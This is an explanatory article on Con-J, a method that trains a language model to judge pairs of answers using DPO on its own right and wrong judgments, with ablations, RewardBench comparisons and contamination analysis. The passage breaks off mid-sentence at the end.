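# Con-J: training a language model to judge answers from its own contrasting judgments

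## What is a scalar reward model, and why replace it with a judge that writes?

Con-J is a method for training a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better and to write down its reasons. Ziyi Ye and seven co-authors at Tsinghua University, the company Baichuan AI and the University of Copenhagen developed it to replace the scalar reward model. They posted a preprint, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, in October 2024, then revised and renamed it for the machine-learning conference ICLR. The renamed paper, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), explains that "Con-J" is short for "contrastive judgments".

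### Preference data and the reward model

Training starts from preference data, where each record contains a question, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. In one record from the paper, the question is to find the height of a rectangular box with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. Answer 1 gives the formula (volume equals base times height), substitutes the numbers and gets 6 decimetres, which is right. Answer 2 sets up the correct division, 96 by 16, but gets 5. Answer 1 is labelled as better.

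Developers collect labels like this because people find it easier to compare two texts than to write an excellent one. Developers then use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later work mostly builds on the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm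 adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The reward model stands in for the contractors, who could not grade every answer the language model produces during training. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. But the last stage uses the reward model's scores instead of the contractors' own judgments, so if those scores misrepresent what people like, it trains the language model on the same errors.

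A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer, often called a value head, that gives an answer a single number. The number has no natural unit. What gives it meaning is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns the scores of two competitors into a probability that one beats the other. Write r(a⁺) for the score of the preferred answer and r(a⁻) for the score of the other one. Then

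P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the first figure of their paper, Ye and colleagues give the two answers to the box question illustrative scores of 5 and 1. The difference is 4, and σ(4) is about 0.98, so a model with these scores predicts about a 98% chance that a person prefers answer 1. Scores of 105 and 101 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

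Training chooses the model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each record, the training program computes a loss, −log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. When the label agrees with the scores 5 and 1, the loss is about 0.02 and the parameters barely change. If the label favoured answer 2 instead, the loss would be about 4.02, and the program would make a much larger adjustment to lower the first score and raise the second. The program needs only the label for this and doesn't use the reason behind it.

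The model just described is pointwise, meaning that it reads the question with one answer and scores that answer alone. A pairwise scalar model reads the question with both answers, and its output r(a⁺, a⁻) is already a comparison, so the probability is σ(r(a⁺, a⁻)). Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued for joint reading in *LLM-Blender* on the ground that good models produce answers that differ only subtly, and that even people struggle to rate such answers without seeing them side by side. Ranking N answers by comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, whereas a pointwise model needs only N scores. The order of the answers can also change the result, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled it during training. Ye and colleagues tried both kinds of model and found no significant difference on their own data, so reading the answers together does not seem to fix the problems with scalar models.

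### No reasons, and the wrong lessons

Ye and colleagues object that a scalar model doesn't explain its preferences, so a person has no reasoning to check. They also object that it is prone to learning accidental patterns in the preference data. For example, if most of the preferred answers in a dataset happen to be long, the model will tend to favour long answers.

In slides for the conference, Ye and colleagues illustrate two problems with scalar models using a choice between two shampoos. A buyer may like one for its price or for its quality, but a scalar model outputs only a high score in either case. If the better shampoo happens to be yellow, the model may also learn that yellow shampoo is better.

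The problem in the shampoo example is general. A label records which answer won, but not the quality that decided it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity: the model has to infer that quality from statistical patterns across many records, and surface features are the easiest patterns to find. It is hard to tell from the scores which quality a model has learned. In the paper's full version of the box question, answer 1 is correct and also much longer than answer 2, so a model that had learned arithmetic and one that had learned to count words could both give answer 1 a 5 and answer 2 a 1.

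Length is the best documented of these patterns. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present, that found reward models favouring or otherwise tracking length independently of quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer more than twice as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding, but none of the five did. The oldest model performed at chance when the two answers were of similar length and did well only when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, erred the other way and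 sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

A scalar reward model gives no explanation because it outputs only a number, and any judge that writes will supply at least some kind of explanation. The accidental patterns, however, come from the labels, so a judge trained on the same labels gets the same ambiguous evidence. If it is less prone to picking them up, the reason must be something else, such as what the model had learned before this training or the process of writing a rationale. Ye and colleagues claim that it is less prone, and they tested this with deliberately biased data.

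### Judges that write

A generative judge compares two answers by writing a judgment, which consists of a rationale (the written explanation) followed by a verdict (answer 1 or answer 2). It needs no added layer because language models already write text. In Ye and colleagues' version, a short instruction tells the model that it is an evaluation expert and asks it to choose by coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The question and the two answers follow. The model replies in a fixed format with one field for the rationale and one for the number of the better answer, which a simple program extracts.

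For the box question, the sample judgment in the paper credits answer 1 with a complete solution and objects that "Answer 2 contains a calculation error." The verdict is 1. The scores 5 and 1 express the same preference, but here a reader can redo the division and find that 96 divided by 16 is indeed 6. It is a thin explanation, and it leaves the reader to locate the error. It does at least commit the judge to a claim about arithmetic that could turn out false, and a judge that merely liked long answers would have to invent such a claim. (Language models can of course do that too.)

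Scalar models still have an advantage in reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each answer. They output that number directly, whereas a written verdict has to be converted into one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same small language model and the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at picking the better of two answers, but most of that advantage vanished in reinforcement learning when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward. They suspect that a judge is nearly certain of its verdict once it has written out its reasoning, so the probability no longer reflects how much better one answer is. Rewarding each answer by the number of rival answers it beat worked better. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes the same trade-off and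 tries to combine the strengths of both approaches by training a model to write reasoning that helps it predict a score.

In 2024 there were two established ways to get such a judge. The simpler was to prompt a strong model without any further training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which proposed this for evaluating chatbots, reported that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But the strong models belonged to companies such as OpenAI, so users paid for every call, could not inspect the training data, and could not rely on the model staying the same.

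The other way was to fine-tune a smaller, open model to imitate judgments written by a strong model. Con-J was later compared with two judges trained this way.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, built Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters. They sorted real user questions into 58 scenarios, from summarising to writing code, and wrote 332 criteria by hand to guide GPT-4 as it compared pairs of answers. They discarded judgments that contradicted the existing human labels, then trained Auto-J on the 3,436 pairwise judgments that remained and on 960 critiques of single answers. On their own test, which allowed ties, Auto-J agreed with human labels 55.0% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the model they started from and 62.3% for GPT-4.

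*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) relies on a much larger body of machine-written text. The researchers began with a dataset that held five answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5. They paired the answers, took the higher-scoring one in each pair as the winner, and asked GPT-4 to describe the two answers' similarities and differences. This gave 200,000 pairwise examples under 1,000 evaluation criteria. They trained one model to grade single answers and another to compare pairs, then merged the two models' parameters. On four tests of pairwise comparison, the merged judges roughly halved the gap between open judges and GPT-4.

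Ye and colleagues wanted to do without the written examples. Their main argument is that good written judgments are harder to obtain than preference labels. People often know which answer they prefer but have trouble saying why, and as models improve, people may no longer be able to write better judgments than the models do. This argues against having humans write the examples, but Auto-J and Prometheus 2 had already avoided that by using GPT-4. The objection to using GPT-4 is dependence on an outside model, whose blind spots the student will tend to copy. For example, Auto-J's filter removed the cases in which GPT-4 and the human labellers disagreed. Those were the cases from which a judge could have learned something about people that GPT-4's judgments missed. Ye and colleagues also had much more data, with about 120,000 preference labels for creative writing alone, while Auto-J learned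 from a few thousand pairwise judgments.

### Imitation and contrast

A label alone contains no text to imitate, so using labels to train a judge that writes requires a method other than imitation.

Auto-J and Prometheus 2 were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate target texts by making each next word of the target more probable given the prompt. SFT includes no examples of bad texts marked as bad, which Ye and colleagues think is a particular weakness for training judges. A judgment that finds logical errors in answer 1 and prefers answer 2 may be right for one question, and a nearly identical judgment with the answers swapped may be right for another. A model that imitates both can become fluent in their shared phrasing without getting better at telling which answer has the errors.

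Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts for the same prompt, making the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to RLHF that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO measures how far each text's probability has moved from its value under a frozen copy of the model from before training. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get larger corrections. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

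DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but its score for a text is the shift in that text's probability since the start of training. The difference between two scores goes through the same function σ. A scalar reward model applies the formula to two answers to the box question, while Con-J applies it to two judgments of those answers, one ending in verdict 1 and the other in verdict 2. The model writes both judgments itself, and the human label determines which is right. DPO then trains the model on the pair, so neither a person nor GPT-4 has to write a judgment for it to copy.

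## How does Con-J turn preference labels into a trained judge, and which parts matter?

Con-J starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that can already write judgments, though not very accurate ones. Ye and colleagues sample judgments from this model, filter them by the human label, and train the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

### Sampling and filtering

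For each record, the model writes eight judgments from the same prompt. They differ because the program picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Ye and colleagues set it to 1.0 for sampling, so less likely wordings sometimes appear, and to 0 for testing, so the judge always picks the most probable token. Each judgment is limited to 512 tokens and has two fields, rationale and verdict, in JSON, a standard text format. Ye's model card for the public version, *Con-J-Qwen2-7B*, gives a Chinese prompt with the same two fields.

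A program then compares each verdict with the label. For the box question, a judgment with verdict 1 is positive and one with verdict 2 is negative. The program can't use the label to check the rationale, so a judgment that picks answer 1 for its neat layout counts as positive, just like one that redoes the division.

Judgments with no readable verdict also count as negative. Some are in the wrong format, and others hit the 512-token limit before giving a verdict. When Ye and colleagues did not count the cut-off judgments as negative, the model's outputs kept getting longer during training. They concede that a fixed limit could hurt performance on tasks that need longer reasoning.

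Sampling often produces no contrast because all eight verdicts agree. If all eight are wrong, the model has no correct judgment to train on for a record it badly needs to learn from. Ye and colleagues therefore use hint-driven sampling to add two judgments per record. They request one rationale after telling the model that answer 1 is better than answer 2, and another after telling it the reverse. For the second, the model must justify the answer that gives 96 ÷ 16 as 5. If the model doesn't return valid JSON, a fallback prompt requests only the rationale and the program fills in the verdict. In the training data, both judgments follow the ordinary prompt, without the hints.

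The true hint comes from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that trains a model on its own reasoning when it reaches the right answer. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, explain that a model trained this way cannot improve on problems it initially fails. STaR therefore gives the model the correct answer to those problems and has it reason backwards. Con-J also needs the false hint because DPO requires a text to reject.

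Other developers handle one-sided records differently. *J4R* (2025) trained a judge on pairs drawn from 20 judgments per prompt, all written by a larger model. If all 20 verdicts were right or all were wrong, it kept the record but trained the judge to give its verdict without reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (2026) discards a record if every readable judgment of it is wrong. Hints keep such records and still provide rationales for them, but the model writes those rationales to fit a conclusion it has been given. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used true hints to train a judge called DeepSeek-GRM and reported that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

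### How many pairs?

Suppose four of the eight judgments of the box question are right and four are wrong. Ye and colleagues define the contrastive pairs as the "direct product" of the two sets, which pairs every right judgment with every wrong one, and their pseudocode does the same. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, but they also write that eight samples allow at most 4. The lower figure would be correct if each judgment could appear in only one pair.

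The size of the training set fits the lower figure better. The final Math model was trained on 64,000 pairs built from about 50,000 records. If the hints supplied a pair for nearly every record, repeated sampling can't have added many more than 14,000, unless Ye and colleagues left many pairs unused.

The hints add one more pair to the box question under either count, for a total of 17 or 5. If all eight verdicts had been the same, the hinted pair would be the only one.

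### The loss

For a prompt p with a right judgment j⁺ and a wrong judgment j⁻, the DPO loss is

ℓ_DPO = −log σ( η [ log(π(j⁺|p) / π₀(j⁺|p)) − log(π(j⁻|p) / π₀(j⁻|p)) ] ).

Here π(j|p) is the probability that the model in training writes judgment j given prompt p, and π₀(j|p) is the same probability under the frozen copy. Each logarithm therefore measures how much a judgment's probability has shifted since training began. The constant η scales the difference between the two shifts.

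At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. For example, if training then raises the log-ratio to +2 for the right judgment (about 7 times its original probability) and lowers it to −3 for the wrong one (about a twentieth of its original probability), the difference is 5. With η = 0.1, the value used in *J4R*, the loss is then −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

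Log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give exactly the same loss, although the right judgment would then be about 7 times *less* probable than before. DPO rewards only the gap, so training can make both judgments less likely and shift probability to some third text that nobody has checked. As a safeguard, Ye and colleagues add an SFT loss that rewards the model for making the right judgment probable in its own right:

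ℓ_SFT = −log π(j⁺|p), and ℓ_final = ℓ_DPO + α ℓ_SFT, with α = 10⁻⁶.

This weight is unusually small. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives the two losses equal weight. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) also keeps the SFT term small, and includes it for a similar reason, to prevent over-optimization. Ye and colleagues say they chose a small weight because every right judgment contains the same JSON template, so a heavier SFT term could quickly raise the probability of right judgments and might damage the judge. To set the weight, they tracked this probability during training and looked for a value that kept it fairly steady.

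Shared wording is also the weakness of imitation described earlier. In "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2", only the two numbers depend on which answer is wrong, so a model that imitates such sentences can lower most of its loss by learning the other nine words. In a DPO pair, both judgments belong to the *same* prompt. Wording that they share tends to raise or lower both log-ratios together and so largely cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the words that say which answer has the errors. (Real judgments differ in much more than two words, so the cancellation is only partial.)

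### A comparison on the same labels

Ye and colleagues compared Con-J with scalar models on three private commercial datasets. Creation has about 120,000 records of tasks such as writing poems and headlines. Math has about 50,000, mainly middle- and high-school problems, and Code has another 50,000. The data came from open datasets, ChatGPT and a commercial chatbot. One annotator labelled each record and a second checked the label. Con-J and the scalar models all started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and learned from the same labels. The table gives the percentage of test records on which each model picked the labelled answer. Guessing would score 50.

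| Model | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on these data | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Scalar model, pointwise | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Scalar model, pairwise | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Con-J leads the pointwise scalar model by 3.0 points in Creation, 0.2 in Math and 0.7 in Code, but only the Creation lead is statistically significant. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) called Con-J's performance "comparable" to the scalar model's in the preprint abstract of *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. In the conference version they wrote that Con-J "outperforms" it, though the numbers had not changed. "Comparable" is more accurate for Math and Code.

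Con-J also beats GPT-4o on all three datasets, but so do the scalar models, so the advantage comes from the training data and not from the written judgments. GPT-4o was barely better than chance on Creation, presumably because these annotators' taste in poems and headlines is hard to guess without examples.

Con-J and the scalar models used the same labels, but differed in effort and training settings. Con-J needs ten written judgments per record before training, or about 1.2 million for the 120,000 Creation records. The batch sizes also differed, as did the peak learning rates according to the conference version, which lists 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the scalar models and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Con-J. In the preprint, Ye and colleagues gave the higher rate for both. They took these values from common practice for models of this size. Different settings might have narrowed or widened a gap of 3 points, and leads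 of 0.2 and 0.7 are too small to interpret.

### Removing one part at a time

Ye and colleagues also trained versions of Con-J with one part missing. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the full method.

| Version | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6* | 63.4* | 61.7* |
| SFT only, on right judgments | 54.6* | 64.2* | 63.5* |
| No hints | 61.3* | 77.4* | 68.2 |
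| No SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3* | 70.3 |
| No rationale | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Full Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

The accuracy comes from the contrast between right and wrong judgments and from the hints. The rationales add none on these datasets.

Training on right judgments alone gains at most 1.8 points over the untrained model, while the full method gains between 8 and 22. Mahan and colleagues found much the same with a nearly identical method they developed separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, on UltraFeedback, a public set of 61,000 preference pairs. The untrained model agreed with 67.75% of the held-out labels. Training it to imitate its own correct judgments left agreement at 67.4%, while DPO on right and wrong judgments raised it to 73.9%, level with a scalar model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël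 and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that SFT was consistently less effective than DPO, though its models score answers by probability and don't write judgments.

One of Mahan and colleagues' results doesn't fit this pattern. They also trained a model to imitate rationales written by a model that had been told the right verdict, and it did as well as the DPO version on held-out UltraFeedback data. A plausible reason is that true hints supply examples from the records a model always gets wrong, which it would never see if it imitated only its own unaided successes. But the SFT-only version of Con-J also trained on the right judgments, apparently including the hinted ones, and hardly improved. The two experiments used different models and data, and neither shows why imitation worked in one and not in the other. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, however, Mahan and colleagues' imitator was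 less accurate than the untrained model. They suspect that the hinted rationales were too unlike what the model would have written by itself.

Removing the hints lowers Con-J's score by 11.1 points in Creation and 7.6 in Math. The 1.9-point drop in Code is not significant. Without hints, every record with a one-sided set of judgments is left out of training. This removes hard cases and also leaves fewer pairs to learn from, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the lower scores. Ye and colleagues don't report how many records are lost. Hints mattered far less for DeepSeek-GRM. In the imitation stage of its training, Liu and colleagues measured an overall score of 68.8 across several benchmarks, which fell to 68.0 without the hinted judgments and to 67.4 without the unhinted ones. They attribute the hinted judgments' smaller contribution to the shortcuts. But that stage used no wrong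 judgments, so its results are weak evidence of what a false hint contributes to DPO.

Removing the SFT term made a significant difference only in Math, where accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The term is meant to keep right judgments from losing probability during training. To measure that loss, Ye and colleagues trained without the term and averaged η log(π(j⁺|p) / π₀(j⁺|p)) over the test data. The average was −0.73 in Creation, −0.46 in Code and −2.37 in Math, so right judgments lost the most probability in the dataset with the significant drop in accuracy.

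It is still odd that such a small term could prevent it. If η is 0.1, the DPO loss at the start of training pushes up the log-probability of a right judgment with a strength of η/2 = 0.05. The SFT term adds only 0.000001, a push 50,000 times weaker. The significance test compares verdicts on test records, not repeated runs, so it does not rule out that two training runs would have differed by a few points anyway. I would not rely much on this row of the table.

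Rationales are the most surprising part that Con-J can do without. When the judge is prompted to give only a verdict, none of the differences from full Con-J is significant. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers often already contain step-by-step reasoning, so the judge gains little by writing its own. This is plausible for Math, where an answer usually shows its working. It is less convincing for Creation, where rationales also made no significant difference even though a headline contains no reasoning.

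The version without rationales also scores 3.2 points higher than the pointwise scalar model in Creation, so Con-J's one significant advantage over scalar models can't depend on writing rationales. It could come from keeping the language model's original output layer, the DPO loss or the training settings, which the experiments don't separate. A developer who wanted only accuracy on data like these could skip generating ten judgments per record, because without rationales the right and wrong outputs are just the two possible verdicts.

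Before training, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Mahan and colleagues' model on UltraFeedback from 52.25% to 67.75%. After training, a version that gave only verdicts did about as well on that dataset as the one that reasoned first, but the reasoning version did better on unfamiliar questions. Training on labels seems able to replace written reasoning when the test questions resemble the training questions.

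Ye and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether better rationales would help. They had GPT-4o rate the correct judgment in each of 12,000 Math pairs and kept the 9,050 pairs where GPT-4o agreed with that judgment's verdict. They then trained one judge on 3,181 pairs whose rationales had top ratings and another on 3,181 pairs with lower ratings. The first reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%, against 63.4% for the untrained model. This suggests that rationale quality can matter, even though simply including rationales added nothing. But GPT-4o probably gives top ratings more often on easy, clearly labelled questions, and a judge might learn more from those regardless of the rationale.

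## How does Con-J compare with other judges on RewardBench and beyond?

Creation, Math and Code are private, so other researchers can't rerun those comparisons. Ye and colleagues also trained a public version of Con-J from the same Qwen2-7B-Instruct model, and Ye released it on 20 September 2024. They trained it on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.1, a set of about 82,000 preference pairs that Skywork AI selected from public datasets.

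Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that people labelled only about 17% of the pairs and GPT-4 another 10%. The rest, nearly three quarters, come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the questions and the answers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled which answer in each of these pairs was better, so the public Con-J learned mainly to reproduce ArmoRM's labels.

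### Scores on RewardBench

RewardBench is a 2024 test with 2,985 questions in four categories. Each question has a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50%. Chat has easy pairs, such as a strong model's answer against a weak model's. In Chat Hard, the worse answer is often fluent but responds to a slightly different question. In Safety, a judge should prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and a helpful answer when it only sounds dangerous. In Reasoning, the better answer is correct maths or code, and the worse one contains errors. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four scores.

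| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, before Con-J training | 91.3 | 44.8 | 73.6 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Auto-J | 93.0 | 40.0 | 65.5 | 50.5 | 62.3 |
| Prometheus 2 | 85.5 | 49.1 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| Con-J | 91.3 | 79.6 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |

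The first five rows come from Ye and colleagues, whose table contains only judges that generate text. The scalar row comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

Training raised the Chat Hard score by 34.8 points and left the Chat score unchanged. The untrained model scored below chance on Chat Hard, as did Auto-J and Prometheus 2. Length is a likely reason. In three of the trick sets that make up most of Chat Hard, the worse answer is on average between 1.7 and 2.5 times as long as the better one, so a judge that favours long answers will score below chance on them. Con-J had also trained on similar pairs, because the Skywork data includes 8,504 from OffsetBias, a dataset whose worse answers look well formed but contain specific errors.

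Con-J's lead over GPT-4o is half a point, which is too small to mean much. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 86.7, which would put that version ahead of Con-J. Matching GPT-4o is still a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Ye and colleagues report three other public tests. On UltraFeedback, Con-J scored 73.0 and GPT-4o 72.2. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, GPT-4o scored 69.6 and Con-J 68.4, and training had raised Con-J's score by only 1.2 points. Con-J's largest lead over GPT-4o was on Infinity-Preference, where it scored 81.0 to GPT-4o's 75.0. But all eight models have whole-number scores on that test, which suggests it contains about 100 records, so the lead may amount to six answers.

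### The missing scalar model

The most important comparison for Con-J's case is with a scalar model trained on the same public data. Skywork AI had already built two such models and reported that they ranked first and third on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2024, the month of Con-J's release. The smaller one, in the last row of the table, beats Con-J in every category and by 6.0 points overall. The larger one, with 27 billion parameters, averages 93.8.

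Of the two small models, Con-J started as Qwen2-7B-Instruct and the scalar model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama does not look like the better judge before training. When Ye and colleagues simply prompted it to judge, it averaged 65.7 on RewardBench, 4 points below Qwen2-7B. But a model can be poor at writing verdicts and still be a good basis for a scalar model. Skywork AI had also chosen the data while developing scalar models, and may have tuned its training settings more carefully.

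A scalar model trained from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the Skywork data would have distinguished between these explanations. Ye and colleagues report results for such models only for their private data, where Con-J matched or slightly outperformed them. In the closest public comparison, the scalar model does much better.

### Overlap between the training data and the test

All the models trained on the Skywork data had a possible advantage. RewardBench's lead author, Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, reported that 673 of the benchmark's prompts share a run of at least seven words with a prompt in the dataset. The matches include 530 in maths and code, 65 in Safety, 41 in Chat Hard and 37 in Chat. (The search script goes through the dataset's sources one at a time and counts a prompt again if it matches a second source, so 673 may be slightly too high.)

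Most of the contamination came from Magpie, which gives a language model an empty chat template and has it fill in a question that a user might ask. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of the RewardBench prompts, which the model then reproduced as supposedly new questions.

Prompts with a seven-word match vary in how much text they share. One long prompt, about a guessing game based on the user's personality, seems to appear almost in full in both datasets, while other matches may share only a stock phrase from a programming exercise. Ye and colleagues removed identical prompts from their training data, but this would not catch a prompt with one changed word.

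The script compares only the prompts, so a match doesn't show that Con-J had seen the test answers or their labels. It could still have seen a correct solution to the same problem, which would help most in Reasoning. Up to 37% of the Reasoning prompts have a match, which could in principle account for Con-J's whole 18-point gain there. In Chat Hard the figure is 9%, so most of Con-J's 35-point gain would remain even if it judged all of those prompts correctly only because of the overlap.

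There is good evidence that the overlap did not inflate the scalar scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed about 5,000 matching pairs and retrained both models. The smaller model's mean score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the matches that remained made almost no difference. They suspect that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. This also makes it less likely that the overlap greatly inflated Con-J's score, although Ye and colleagues report no retraining on cleaned data.

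The RewardBench leaderboard, now frozen, puts a warning sign on models known to have trained on the overlapping data. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, arielgera proposed further models for the warning because their public pages listed version 0.1 of the Skywork dataset. Ye's model card lists that version, so Con-J qualifies for the warning. In *Skywork Reward Model Series*, Skywork AI recommends version 0.2 to anyone planning to test on RewardBench.

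### An outside test

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the public version of Con-J on four benchmarks in *CompassJudger-2*. They were not neutral, since they had built a rival judge, but they gave Con-J a RewardBench score of 87.10, slightly above the original 86.5. Their own 7-billion-parameter judge scored 90.96. Con-J's scores on the other three benchmarks look much worse, and each needs some interpretation.

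Con-J scored 38.06 on JudgeBench. *JudgeBench* (2024) built this test from difficult questions with known answers, such as college exam questions and competition maths, which GPT-4o answered several times each. The test pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so differences in style give the judge little help. The judge reads each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the pair counts as wrong if the two verdicts conflict.

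Random guessing would be right in both orders on about 25% of pairs, and always picking answer 1 would score 0, so Con-J's 38.06 is better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used this scoring rule, since they report 23.23 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which would be strangely low if guessing gave 50. If each pair were judged only once, Con-J's accuracy could be anywhere from 38% (if it never contradicted itself) to 69% (if every failure was a contradiction).

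Ye and colleagues had found no sign of a problem with answer order. Con-J chose the first and second answers about equally often on their private data, and swapping them changed average accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. But these averages don't show how many individual verdicts flipped, since flips can cancel out, and JudgeBench counts each flip as a failure.

The scalar Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.29 in *JudgeBench*, but this isn't directly comparable with Con-J's 38.06. A pointwise scalar model gives an answer the same score in either order, so it would score 50 by guessing. The test sets also differ. *JudgeBench* used 350 pairs, while the percentages in Zhang and colleagues fit a set of 620, with Con-J right on 236. Self-contradiction is a real fault in a judge, and the scalar model avoids it by design. The size of the gap is weaker evidence of which model better recognises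 a correct answer.

Con-J scored 52.35 on JudgerBenchV2, a benchmark from the CompassJudger-2 paper. This isn't a percentage of correct verdicts either, but the average of 71.30 and 100 − 66.61. The first number is Con-J's percentage agreement with the reference verdicts, and 66.61 is a penalty for ranking and scoring ten chatbots differently from the reference. The reference is the majority vote of three large language models, so a low score means disagreement with those models and not necessarily with people. Even so, Con-J scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not trained as a judge and scored 57.14.

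RMB, another reward-model benchmark, tests a judge on comparing pairs of answers and on picking the best of several. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 71.50 for Con-J in their main table and 79.50 in the appendix, so one of the two must be a mistake. The appendix figure is more likely to be correct, because the two component scores listed there, 84.80 and 74.20, average exactly 79.50. If it is correct, Con-J beats every other model in the main table on RMB, including their own 7B judge at 73.90. The main table's overall average for Con-J uses the lower figure.

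All these numbers also depend on the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they used the Chinese prompt from Ye's model card for Con-J. A judge trained on a single template may do worse with another. They did test a rival judge, RISE-Judge-32B, for this kind of sensitivity. When they added a sentence to its prompt saying that users prefer more detailed answers, its Chat Hard score fell by 10.67 points. Part of that drop may have come from the judge following the added sentence, since longer answers in Chat Hard are often the wrong ones.

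### Whose judgments to learn from

Con-J and the nearly identical method of Mahan and colleagues both learn from judgments that their own starting models wrote. Several judges that score higher on RewardBench add something else, usually another training task or text from a stronger model.

SFR-Judge, from Salesforce's *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, is also trained on preference pairs of judgments, but adds a task called response deduction, in which the model reconstructs the answers from a judgment of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list unverified RewardBench scores of 92.7 for its 70-billion-parameter version and 90.3 for a 12-billion version. Ye and colleagues measured an average of about 84 for Llama 3.1 70B without judge training. The larger SFR-Judge has ten times as many parameters as Con-J, so its lead over Con-J can't be credited to the extra task alone.

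*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* trains its judge, RISE-Judge, first to imitate written judgments and then with DPO. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.20 on RewardBench, against 79.69 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On JudgeBench it scored only 40.48, close to Con-J's score, but the untrained model scored 23.23. That is a gain of about 17 points, twice the gain on RewardBench. Some of the JudgeBench gain may come from RISE-Judge contradicting itself less often when the order of the answers is swapped.

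CompassJudger-2 is the exception among the small judges, with 63.06 on JudgeBench. Zhang and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write eight judgments for each record and kept those with the right verdict. Their judge imitates these texts, and an extra loss widens the gap between the right verdict and its alternatives at the point where the verdict appears. They compared several versions of that loss:

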